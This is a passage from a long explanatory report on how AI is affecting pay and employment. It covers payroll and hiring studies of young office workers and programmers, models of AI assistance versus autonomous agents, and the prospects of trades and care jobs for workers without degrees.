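Similarly, exposure to AI went with higher pay where competition for jobs was weak and lower pay where it was strong. He and colleagues suggest that AI made skilled tasks easier while educated workers kept crowding into the same fields.

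One would expect this if AI helped less educated workers and made highly educated ones less scarce. But pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods had been falling since 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The overall drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the government's crackdown on technology companies, the pandemic and the property slump. The evidence for this explanation for it is weaker, because neither result was statistically significant when they tested whether education or competition had changed the effect of ChatGPT's release. The data are neighbourhood averages of advertised pay in one city, so they can't show what happened to any particular worker.

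### Work that can move abroad

If AI makes a job easier to do, the people who take it up may live in another country. Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, expects easier work to shift to places where labour is cheaper, such as India or the Philippines, and to put "a lot of pressure" on knowledge workers' wages (Angelo, 2026, *Is a college degree still worth it?*, Fortune).

In the Argentine trial, people with little or no higher education used AI to write good business emails. The minimum wage in Argentina was then a little over $1 an hour, so workers like these could compete with American office workers. An American employer would need workers who knew English and understood the business, but AI can help with both.

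Frey's prediction applies mainly to work that people can send over the internet, such as bookkeeping, programming and document review. A nurse practitioner has to examine patients in person, and a licence often ties a professional to a particular place. So the professional tasks that AI opens up most easily to Americans without degrees may also be the ones that employers can most easily send abroad. But offshoring matters less if AI can do the work without anyone's help, because software doesn't cost less abroad.

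### AI that assists and AI that works alone

The early experiments all tested AI that helps a person do a job. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs show that different people benefit when AI can also do the job itself.

In their model, people differ in how many problems they can solve. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable ones, as junior staff do with a manager. AI that assists can only answer questions, while AI that works alone, which they call autonomous, can also do the routine work.

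Suppose each completed job is worth $100, AI can solve 85% of problems, and answering a question takes half as long as doing a job. A complete beginner, who can't solve any problems alone, has to ask for help every time. If people's knowledge is spread evenly from none to complete, the beginner earns about $36 per job without AI. With AI, the model gives two very different results:

- **AI only assists:** The beginner completes 85% of jobs, which makes an average of $85 each. There is more AI capacity than anyone can use, so its advice costs almost nothing. Employers compete for workers, and the beginner earns the full $85.
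- **AI also works alone:** An AI agent could make $85 by doing the job itself, so a firm has to pay $85 for the time it takes to do one. The beginner uses half that much of the agent's time, which costs $42.50 and leaves $42.50 in pay.

An expert who can solve every problem earns the most when AI agents work on their own and the expert helps only when they fail. The agents fail on 15% of jobs, and helping with each failure takes the expert half as long as a job, so one expert can supervise about 13 agents. Each agent costs $85 and produces $100 with the expert's help, so the expert earns about $200, compared with about $158 without AI.

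In this example the beginner gains from both kinds of AI because the AI is capable. If autonomous AI can only do what routine workers do, the least knowledgeable people can lose, because they have to compete with it and the best experts stop helping them and supervise AI instead. People who know about as much as an autonomous AI always lose, because it is a perfect substitute for them. As AI improves, the people who lose are more knowledgeable, and if it could solve every problem, even the top experts would lose.

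Total output is higher when AI can work alone, so a government that restricted AI to giving advice would trade some output for more equal pay. However, the model leaves out some of the biggest worries about AI. It assumes there is always more work to do, so nobody becomes unemployed, and that knowledge can be ranked on a single scale, which the IG experiment contradicts.

Ide and Talamàs warn that experiments with AI that assists workers may not predict the effects of AI that works autonomously. None of the trials described above tested agents that carry out long tasks alone, so the finding that AI helps novices most may already be out of date for some jobs.

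The agents of 2026 fit the autonomous case best in programming and other office work with clear instructions and easily checked results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has overtaken human experts on many such tasks, but that people are still more reliable over long pieces of work and better at judging how sure to be. For now, many agents resemble the capable but imperfect AI in the example, which does most of the work and leaves the exceptions to an expert. A beginner who can't recognise the exceptions can add little to what such an agent does alone.

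AI is closer to an assistant in jobs where the law requires a human decision or someone has to be physically present. Autor's proposal is therefore more plausible for nurses than for office workers hoping to move up into programming or financial analysis. Nurses could use AI to take on more diagnosis and treatment if the rules allowed it.

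## Who has lost or gained work since 2022?

In the United States, employment has fallen most among people in their early twenties in office and computing jobs where AI can do much of the work. Employers have mostly kept their experienced staff in those jobs, and young people's employment has grown in jobs that AI can't do. Payroll data show no mass layoffs, but employers have hired fewer beginners. AI is probably one reason, along with higher interest rates, the end of a pandemic hiring boom and perhaps remote work.

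### The 19% gap among young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month.

The researchers divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure, based mainly on GPT-4's ratings of their tasks. A second measure uses records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, and separates requests that hand over a task from requests for help with it. They report six facts:

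1. There is no sign of widespread job losses. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in more exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. Older workers show no comparable gap.
3. The gap is growing. By the same measure it was 15% in July 2025.
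4. It comes from less hiring. Young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, as have most other workers.
5. The losses are in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI. Where they mainly use it for help, employment is flat or rising.
6. Base pay has barely changed, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

The 19% is the relative gap between two groups of young workers. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people employed in each group in 2022, there were about 89 and 110 in 2026, and 89 is about 19% less than 110. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

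Total employment among young people fell by only 2%. The exposed occupations employed about 57% of young workers in 2022, and the number of young people working in them fell by 11%. That alone would have cut young people's total employment by about 6%, but growth in other occupations made up for most of it. Over the same period, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

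Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures than knowledge gained from practice. A new accountant knows the rules, while one with 20 years' experience also knows which clients tend to hide things. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on experience. However, the pattern for young workers largely disappears when the researchers account for how many graduates each occupation employs.

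Employers also find it easier to hire fewer people than to cut the pay of current staff. According to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), the Bank of Korea has argued that this makes most of the harm from AI fall on people entering the job market.

### Two problems with the payroll data

Some of the decline happened before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, office jobs were safer than most, and young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain by about November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. If exposed jobs had just been returning to normal, the decline should have stopped in late 2022.

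The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment growth at ADP's firms differed by about 13 percentage points between the fifths most and least exposed to AI. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. The Census Bureau's 2024 change to its population estimates may account for some of that. The evidence of a decline is therefore fairly strong for private-sector office work and much weaker for the whole economy.

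### Why education matters to the result

The gap for young workers roughly halves when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. The table shows employment growth in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points, for firms that have been ADP clients since 2018.

| Age | No adjustment | Adjusted for share of graduates |
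|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the unadjusted figure for the youngest group is clearly different from zero. The adjusted figure of −9.1 is borderline. In the larger sample of firms that starts in 2021, the adjusted figure shrinks to about −6 and could be due to chance.

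The adjustment makes such a difference because AI exposure and education are hard to separate. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Comparing exposed with unexposed jobs therefore largely means comparing office work with work on building sites, in kitchens and on hospital wards.

The smaller gap has two possible explanations. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the adjusted figure is closer to AI's real effect. Or AI may be especially good at the work that college prepares people for. Adjusting for education would then remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure, and the larger, unadjusted figure would be the better estimate.

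Both readings are discouraging for someone deciding whether to go to college, because entry-level jobs in graduate occupations have become harder to get either way. The problem should eventually ease if it comes from missed schooling, as a generation that didn't miss school enters the job market, but it could persist if it comes from AI, which is likely to keep improving.

Results for different kinds of occupation give some support to each reading. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and AI exposure made little difference to the size of the fall. This suggests a general problem with graduate jobs. But in occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, their employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, which a shortage of graduate jobs can't easily explain.

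### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if earlier growth had continued. They extended the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar employment to the present, according to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, an article for the news site Axios. There would now be about 33.4 million such jobs on that trend, compared with the actual total of about 31.9 million.

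White-collar employment is about 1.5 million jobs below its old trend. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the other 800,000 or so are jobs that would have been added if the trend had continued. The rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023.

The estimate depends heavily on that trend. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than the trend assumes, perhaps because more people were retiring, then no jobs are missing. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

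The fall of 700,000 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a forecast. It also suggests the ADP figures are slightly too optimistic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and surviving firms tend to grow faster than average.

The Burning Glass report also found signs that beginners were affected most. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. In the economy as a whole, the entry-level share had hardly changed.

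### Firms that adopted AI

If AI is the reason employers hire fewer beginners, the decline should be larger at firms that use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tested this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using the online career histories of workers at about 281,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 3.7% of firms had done so by March 2025, but they were large and accounted for about 16% of the jobs.

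Until 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. It then began to fall at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at the other firms. Senior employment kept growing. As in the payroll data, slower hiring was the main cause of the junior decline. Juniors already at the adopting firms became less likely to leave and very slightly more likely to be promoted.

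Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that tasks AI can do became less common in postings for junior jobs at firms that had adopted AI, and that these firms did not add senior tasks in their place. This is a bad sign for Autor's proposal, which relies on employers using AI to give less experienced people harder work.

But junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. In that case, hiring could recover if AI does less than those firms expected. Alternatively, something else, such as the slump in technology, may have affected adopters most. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the same decline when they compared firms within the same industry, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

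### An accident of contract dates

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found a better way to separate AI from everything else. They studied GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests and explains code, at 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of American programmers. All of them already used GitHub, a Microsoft service for storing and managing code, when the business version of Copilot came out in January 2023. (Dillon works for Microsoft.)

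Buying new software in a large company takes lawyers, security staff and budget managers, so it is easiest when they are already meeting to review a contract with the same supplier. The dates of these reviews were fixed before Copilot existed, so some firms had an early opportunity to buy it and others had a late one. That timing should have nothing to do with whether a firm was about to hire more or fewer programmers.

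A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical staff a month. Only a minority of firms adopted Copilot because of a review, so the effect on those firms must be larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption reduced their technical hiring by 29%, to about 39 hires a quarter instead of 55.

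Nearly all of the reduction came from beginners who write code:

- Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%.
- Hiring of experienced software engineers did not change, but the new recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience and were more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate.
- Other junior technical jobs, which involve less coding, showed no clear change. Code-heavy work went from 72% of junior technical hires to 52%.
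- Firms did not lay off more people, and their total technical staff hardly changed, because a year's hiring is small compared with the existing workforce.

The researchers found that reviews did not affect hiring before Copilot came out, or hiring of staff such as accountants, who don't use it. This makes it hard to blame budget cycles or general hiring freezes.

AI helped novices most in early experiments, but a firm whose junior programmers get more done needs fewer of them unless it wants much more code. Adopting AI also did not lead these firms to shift hiring to India, where many of them have engineers, and if anything, hiring slowed more there. So far, then, AI has not sent programming work abroad in the way Frey expects.

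This is the strongest evidence that AI has reduced hiring, but it covers one tool in one field. Programmers these firms turned down may have found work elsewhere. The data end in June 2025, before most companies could buy AI agents that write whole programs, so the effect could be larger now.

### Studies that find little

Several studies have found hardly any effect on employment or pay. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to government records for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time, but made no measurable difference to earnings or hours in any occupation. The results rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

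Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little AI exposure, which suggests a more general cause.

American survey data support the same conclusion. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Chandar, one of the three researchers behind the payroll study, found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations in a monthly government survey. That fits Fairlie and Wu's finding on recent graduates' unemployment.

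These findings conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's workers, so even a large drop in their employment barely affects the total. Government surveys include too few young people in each occupation to measure their employment precisely. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI was much less capable. Data on the earnings and hours of people in work also can't show how many others failed to get a job.

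French data fit this explanation. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), found that since late 2022 employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others. It found no discernible fall in the total number of workers.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make borrowing and expansion more expensive for firms, so they hire less. Postings for junior and senior jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, according to findings by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet reported in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*. If AI were replacing only beginners, junior postings should have fallen further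 than senior ones.

A general hiring slowdown can still hurt young people most, because they have to find jobs while older workers who already have one can stay in it. Jobs exposed to AI often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, and a slowdown would show up first among 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree, where people start younger.

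They also found that interest rates explain almost none of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to rates include construction, which has little AI exposure, and adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap at 18 points. The gap has also kept growing since rates peaked. But their measure of rate sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make physical goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on technology firms.

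Over-hiring is a good explanation for part of the decline in technology hiring. Among firms in Raymond and Dillon's study that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that wider problems of this kind account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022. Over-hiring in technology explains less elsewhere, since excluding computing occupations hardly changes the gap in the payroll data and excluding technology firms narrows it only slightly.

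Remote work is the most serious alternative to AI as an explanation for lower junior hiring. Beginners learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. Many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI, so it is easy to confuse their effects. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and lower junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work.

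Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*. Junior postings in occupations exposed to AI fell more than senior ones, but the gap opened in 2021–22 and its trend did not shift when ChatGPT came out. Remote work accounted for the gap.

In the payroll data, by contrast, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. Young people have also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk. The two studies that favour remote work as the explanation rely on job postings, or on postings and online profiles. Payroll records cover people whom firms pay, which is a reason to trust the payroll result more on this point, though the firms in ADP's data are larger than average.

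AI has therefore almost certainly reduced the hiring of junior programmers, and probably of workers in some other office jobs, but it is unclear by how much. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for interest rates, remote work and education together, the gap for young workers falls to 8 points and could be due to chance. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their research, they say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI has caused.

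### Differences by sex, college and seniority

Women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age. Within the most exposed fifth of occupations, men more often do technical work such as software development. In ADP's payroll data, young women's employment has also fallen more steeply than young men's, because more of them held the exposed jobs that shrank. The true difference between the sexes may be smaller, because the firms in the data have unusually many exposed jobs, especially among women.

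At firms that adopted AI, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that employment fell most among junior workers from mid-ranking universities, and less among those from the most and least prestigious ones. Experience may protect people without degrees less well than graduates. In occupations with few graduates, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI extends to workers aged up to 30.

The fall in starting pay has depended more on seniority than on age. Azar and colleagues found that by 2026 the relative fall in starting wages in highly exposed occupations had reached about 7.5% for junior jobs and 3.2% for mid-level ones, with no clear change for senior jobs. Their data cover industries such as finance, information and professional services. Junior staff over 40 lost out as well as those in their twenties, so someone who retrains and starts again in a junior job may face the same lower starting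 pay as a new graduate.

The payroll data conflict with this, since they show no clear link between AI exposure and young people's starting pay. Azar and colleagues' figures for starting pay are partly estimates based on job titles, postings and other sources, so the payroll records are probably more reliable for the workers they cover. But advertised wages, which are not estimates, also fell, by nearly 9%.

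### What a missing first job costs

Most young people who miss out on an office job find other work, but a bad start can reduce their pay for years. The best evidence comes from recessions. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz followed Canadian men who finished college in good and bad years. Those who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten.

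If the loss shrinks steadily from 9% to nothing over ten years, it adds up to about 45% of a year's pay, or $27,000 for someone who would otherwise have earned $60,000 a year. Less advantaged graduates did worse than average, and some never caught up.

The graduates who recovered mostly did so by moving to better employers, which has become harder in exposed occupations. Azar and colleagues found that moves directly between jobs fell by about 29% in highly exposed occupations, relative to those with little exposure. Workers in the highly exposed occupations became more likely to stay in their jobs and no more likely to drop out of work. They also became less likely to leave over low pay, so employers have less reason to raise it.

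Employers start hiring beginners again when a recession ends. If AI has permanently taken over beginners' tasks, the losses could last longer than they did in Canada. Graduates who spend those years working in a shop or a warehouse also don't gain the experience that employers now want. Even employers who need experienced staff have little reason to train beginners if they can recruit people trained by another firm.

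## Which jobs still support a household without a bachelor's degree?

The typical American electrician, plumber or licensed practical nurse earns just enough to support a small family in a cheap city. The typical truck driver earns slightly too little. Clerks and home care aides need a second wage in the household, yet home care will probably add far more jobs over the next decade than any of these other occupations.

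Hands-on work can therefore make up for only some of the office jobs that AI takes over. Machines still can't do most hands-on work, but the well-paid trades have few new places, and the work is hard on the body.

### Six jobs and one budget

Suppose a couple with one child rent a home in an inexpensive city such as Wichita. One parent works full time and the other looks after the child, so they pay nothing for childcare. A modest budget might look like this:

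| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Rent and utilities | $1,400 |
| Food | $850 |
| Car | $750 |
| Health insurance and care | $550 |
| Taxes | $550 |
| Retirement and emergency savings | $400 |
| Everything else | $500 |
| **Total** | **$5,000** |

The amounts are illustrative. They total $60,000 a year, slightly above the bottom of the middle-class band, which is $58,300, or two-thirds of the 2025 median household income. The total includes savings for old age and job loss because economic security requires them. The same family would need much more in Honolulu. In countries where taxes fund health care, the family would pay less in health bills and more in taxes.

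The next table compares this budget with median pay in six jobs. Most of the details come from career guides by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS): *Electricians*, *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, *Licensed Practical and Licensed Vocational Nurses*, *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* and *Home Health and Personal Care Aides*. Newer figures for aides come from a separate BLS table, and newer pay figures for truck drivers come from Wagedex's *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers Salary*, which republishes official data.

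| Job | Median pay | Share of budget | Number of jobs | Growth over ten years | Training | Entry rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed practical nurse | $64,400 | 107% | 666,900 | 3% | About one year | Approved course, exam and licence |
| Electrician | $63,190 | 105% | 821,000 | 9% | Four or five years, paid | High school diploma; licence in most states |
| Plumber | $62,970 | 105% | 504,500 | 4% | Four or five years, paid | High school diploma; licence in most states |
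| Truck driver | $58,640 | 98% | 2.2 million | 4% | Three to six months, then several weeks with a mentor | Commercial licence and medical exam |
| Material recording clerk | $46,120 | 77% | About 19 million in all office support | −4% in all office support | On the job | High school diploma |
| Home health or personal care aide | $35,800 | 60% | 4.7 million | 18% | Short, on the job | Usually a high school diploma; some states require a licence or certificate |

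Pay is for 2025, except for plumbers and clerks, whose figures are for 2024. Material recording clerks track stock and shipments. They include the inventory clerks whose work came to require less expertise after 1980. The job numbers and growth in the clerks' row cover all office and administrative support jobs and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026).

Even in the three jobs that cover the budget, many workers earn less than the median. A tenth of electricians earn less than $42,640, and another tenth earn more than $108,510. Practical nurses' pay varies less. Only a tenth earn less than $49,740, but few earn much more than $80,000.

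Practical nursing has the shortest training of the three, but students usually have to pay for it, while apprentice electricians and plumbers earn a wage as they learn. All three jobs usually require a licence, which protects their pay. By contrast, almost anyone can become a home care aide within weeks, which helps explain why aides' pay stays low even though demand is growing quickly. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for much of this care, so its rates also limit what employers can offer.

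A second wage makes more difference than the choice of trade. An aide and a clerk who both work full time would together earn $81,920, well above the electrician's pay, though they would need to spend some of it on childcare and perhaps a second car.

### The fastest-growing jobs are often poorly paid

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total employment to grow by only 3.5% between 2025 and 2035, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade. The 5.9 million extra jobs include 847,300 for home health and personal care aides, which is about one in seven and 11 times as many as for electricians.

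Some better-paid jobs that don't need a bachelor's degree are also growing fast, but from a small base. Of the 30 fastest-growing occupations on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' list, eight require less than a bachelor's degree and pay more than $60,000. They include industrial machinery mechanics, physical therapist assistants and diagnostic medical sonographers, who scan patients with ultrasound and earn $96,590 with a two-year degree. Together the eight should add about 148,500 jobs, more than half of them for mechanics. Wind turbine technicians, often mentioned in articles about good jobs without a degree, should add 3,500.

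The $35,800 median for aides also overstates what they earn in a year, because it assumes full-time work. *DCW Key Facts Report 2025* (2025), from PHI, a group that campaigns for better jobs in care, puts direct care workers' median yearly earnings at just under $26,000, since many work part time. More than a third live in households with incomes below twice the federal poverty line. Two people each earning $26,000 would make about $52,000 together, about $8,000 short of the $60,000 budget.

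Ten-year projections are uncertain, and the Bureau recommends paying more attention to their direction and relative size than to exact numbers. It usually adjusts for new technology only once there is convincing evidence of a lasting change, so office jobs could shrink faster than it expects.

### Is there a blue-collar boom?

In September 2026 the Burning Glass Institute reported that workers without degrees had one of their best job markets in decades. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, compared unemployment among people with and without degrees in the period to July 2026 with each group's rates since 2003. Unemployment had rarely been lower among people aged 22 to 34 without a degree, while among graduates of the same age it had been higher only during the pandemic and the slow recovery from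 the 2007–09 recession. For most of the past two decades, the two groups' unemployment rates had risen and fallen together.

Levanon attributes the change mainly to the supply of workers. Older tradespeople are retiring, immigration has fallen, and the number of people without degrees is shrinking while the number of graduates grows. Meanwhile, AI is doing more of the entry-level work that companies used to give new graduates. He doubts the change is temporary.

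Dustin Guastella, an official in the Teamsters union, objected in UnHerd (2026) that the boom is mostly an illusion. His main points are:

- **Unemployment:** Workers without degrees still have a harder time finding work. The rate for people aged 25 to 54 is 4.7% for those with only a high school diploma and 2.7% for graduates.
- **Pay:** Graduates still earn 62% more per week, a bigger gap than 20 years ago, and over a third of the jobs added in August 2026 were in low-wage sectors such as food service.
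- **Trades:** Skilled tradespeople are an exception, with wages up 30% in four years, but only because of a wave of retirements and investment that will pass.

The first point is true but doesn't contradict Levanon, who measured how each group's prospects had changed. Unemployment rates understate how far behind less educated people are. Nearly a quarter of young people with only a high school diploma are neither working nor looking for work, compared with about one in seven graduates. That gap is about ten points, compared with two points for unemployment.

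Guastella is too pessimistic about recent pay. Workers without degrees have been catching up with graduates since 2022, according to hourly pay data from Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, but their pay rose only about 3.3% after inflation over four years.

Official figures don't show a 30% jump for the trades either. Electricians' median pay rose 1.3%, from $62,350 in May 2024 to $63,190 in May 2025, while the median for all workers rose 3.0%. These estimates pool several years of surveys, so they change slowly and may not yet reflect a recent surge in pay in areas with many new data centres.

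The shortage of tradespeople may last longer than Guastella expects, because apprenticeships take four or five years. The construction boom is less certain to last. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects data centres and power grid upgrades to create work for electricians, but it forecasts that the number of electrician jobs will grow by less than 1% a year. Levanon is right that the job market has shifted towards people without degrees, but so far the shift has helped them find jobs more than it has helped them find well-paid ones.

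### Jobs that lead to better ones

People without degrees often reach a decent wage in stages. A cashier might become a customer service representative, learn to deal with difficult people, and later move into sales or human resources. Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026) studied these moves in *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, written for Brookings and Opportunity@Work, a non-profit that promotes hiring without degree requirements.

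A "Gateway" job is the middle step between low-paid and better-paid work, and it shares skills with both. To identify these jobs, Opportunity@Work looked at about 130 million job changes between 2015 and 2024, estimated from a government survey. It found that people tend to move into better-paid jobs that use similar skills.

More than 15 million workers without four-year degrees are in occupations highly exposed to AI, meaning those in the top quarter by the share of tasks AI could do. Nearly 11 million of them hold Gateway jobs, such as secretary, bookkeeper and customer service representative. Almost half of the routes from Gateway jobs to better-paid ones are also highly exposed.

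*Written Testimony of Justin Heck* (2026), given to a Senate subcommittee in July, describes two ways AI could block these routes. Employers could offer fewer Gateway jobs, or keep the jobs but automate the tasks that workers learn from. For example, workers learn to calm angry customers by dealing with them. If they only supervise software that handles the calls, they may not qualify for a better job years later. Heck estimates that Americans spend about 13,000 hours in school and 80,000 hours at work over a lifetime, so losing on-the-job learning would matter a great deal.

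There is little evidence that AI stops workers from learning on the job. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer support, workers who had used an AI tool kept some of their improvement when the software went down, which suggests that they had learned from it. But that tool made suggestions to people who still handled every conversation. AI agents that deal with customers on their own could reduce what workers learn.

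The 11 million figure is also an estimate of exposure, not a forecast of job losses. About 37 million people without degrees work in Gateway jobs, so about 70% of them are in occupations that are not highly exposed. These routes were already narrowing before AI. According to Brookings' *Using AI to advance skills-first hiring*, degree requirements and other barriers shut people without degrees out of almost 7.5 million such jobs between 2000 and 2019.

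Even so, losing Gateway jobs could hurt people without degrees more than losing professional jobs hurts graduates. As a group, people without degrees are less exposed to AI than graduates, since they make up most of the American workforce but only 43% of highly exposed workers. But by Heck's figures, they make up 68% of the workers least able to cope with losing a job because of low savings, age or a weak local economy. About 3.5 million people without degrees are both highly exposed and badly placed to adapt, according to Opportunity@Work's *Advancing STAR Mobility in the AI Economy*.

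Workers without a degree also depend more on work experience to prove what they can do. A graduate who can't find a job in finance can still show a degree to a different employer, but a receptionist whose job disappears before they learn bookkeeping has no equivalent proof of skill. Displaced graduates may also apply for the remaining Gateway jobs, and many employers will prefer to hire the graduates.

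### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults at board games and intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless to people because they were refined over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent.

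Large language models have sharpened the contrast, because developers can train them on vast amounts of text but have no comparable record of what it feels like to loosen a rusted pipe. Mistakes also do more harm in the physical world, since a robot that drops a patient can't undo it, whereas an AI agent can retry a failed program in seconds.

Moravec's paradox describes what engineers have found difficult, and it can weaken as they make progress, as it has with driving. By November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in American cities, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars handle ordinary traffic well but still have trouble with unusual situations. That November, California barred them from freeways after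 several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide.

Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. The American company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025, then put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Truck drivers also secure loads, inspect trailers and deal with breakdowns, so companies may automate the long highway stretches first and keep people for the rest. Even so, someone who trains as a truck driver at 20 can't count on the job lasting until retirement.

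Robots work best in places that people have arranged to suit them, such as factories and warehouses, and homes are much harder for them. When the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot in 2025, it planned to have people remotely guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do on its own.

Within the trades, repair work is probably safer from automation than new construction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that wiring a new building is often less complicated than maintaining an old one, because the wires are easier to reach. A robot could learn to install the same sockets in 200 identical flats long before it could find a fault behind the plaster of a 90-year-old house. Care work that involves lifting, washing and reassuring frail people should also be hard to automate, but it pays the least of the six jobs.

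AI can also affect pay without doing the physical work itself. If it can talk a beginner through a repair, more people will be able to do the easier jobs, and the expertise model predicts that those jobs will pay less. Licences would slow this down where the work is dangerous.

### If office workers became electricians

Displaced office workers could also push down pay in the trades by moving into them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs by 2035. If a tenth of the people who would have held those jobs became electricians, there would be about 972,000 electricians, 8.4% more than the 897,000 the bureau forecasts.

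If output per worker stays the same, the pay formula from the expertise model gives these results for different values of σ, which measures how strongly customers respond to lower prices:

| σ | Electricians' pay with a tenth of the displaced workers | With a quarter of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $62,200 | $60,800 |
| 1.5 | $59,900 | $55,700 |
| 0.5 | $53,800 | $43,200 |

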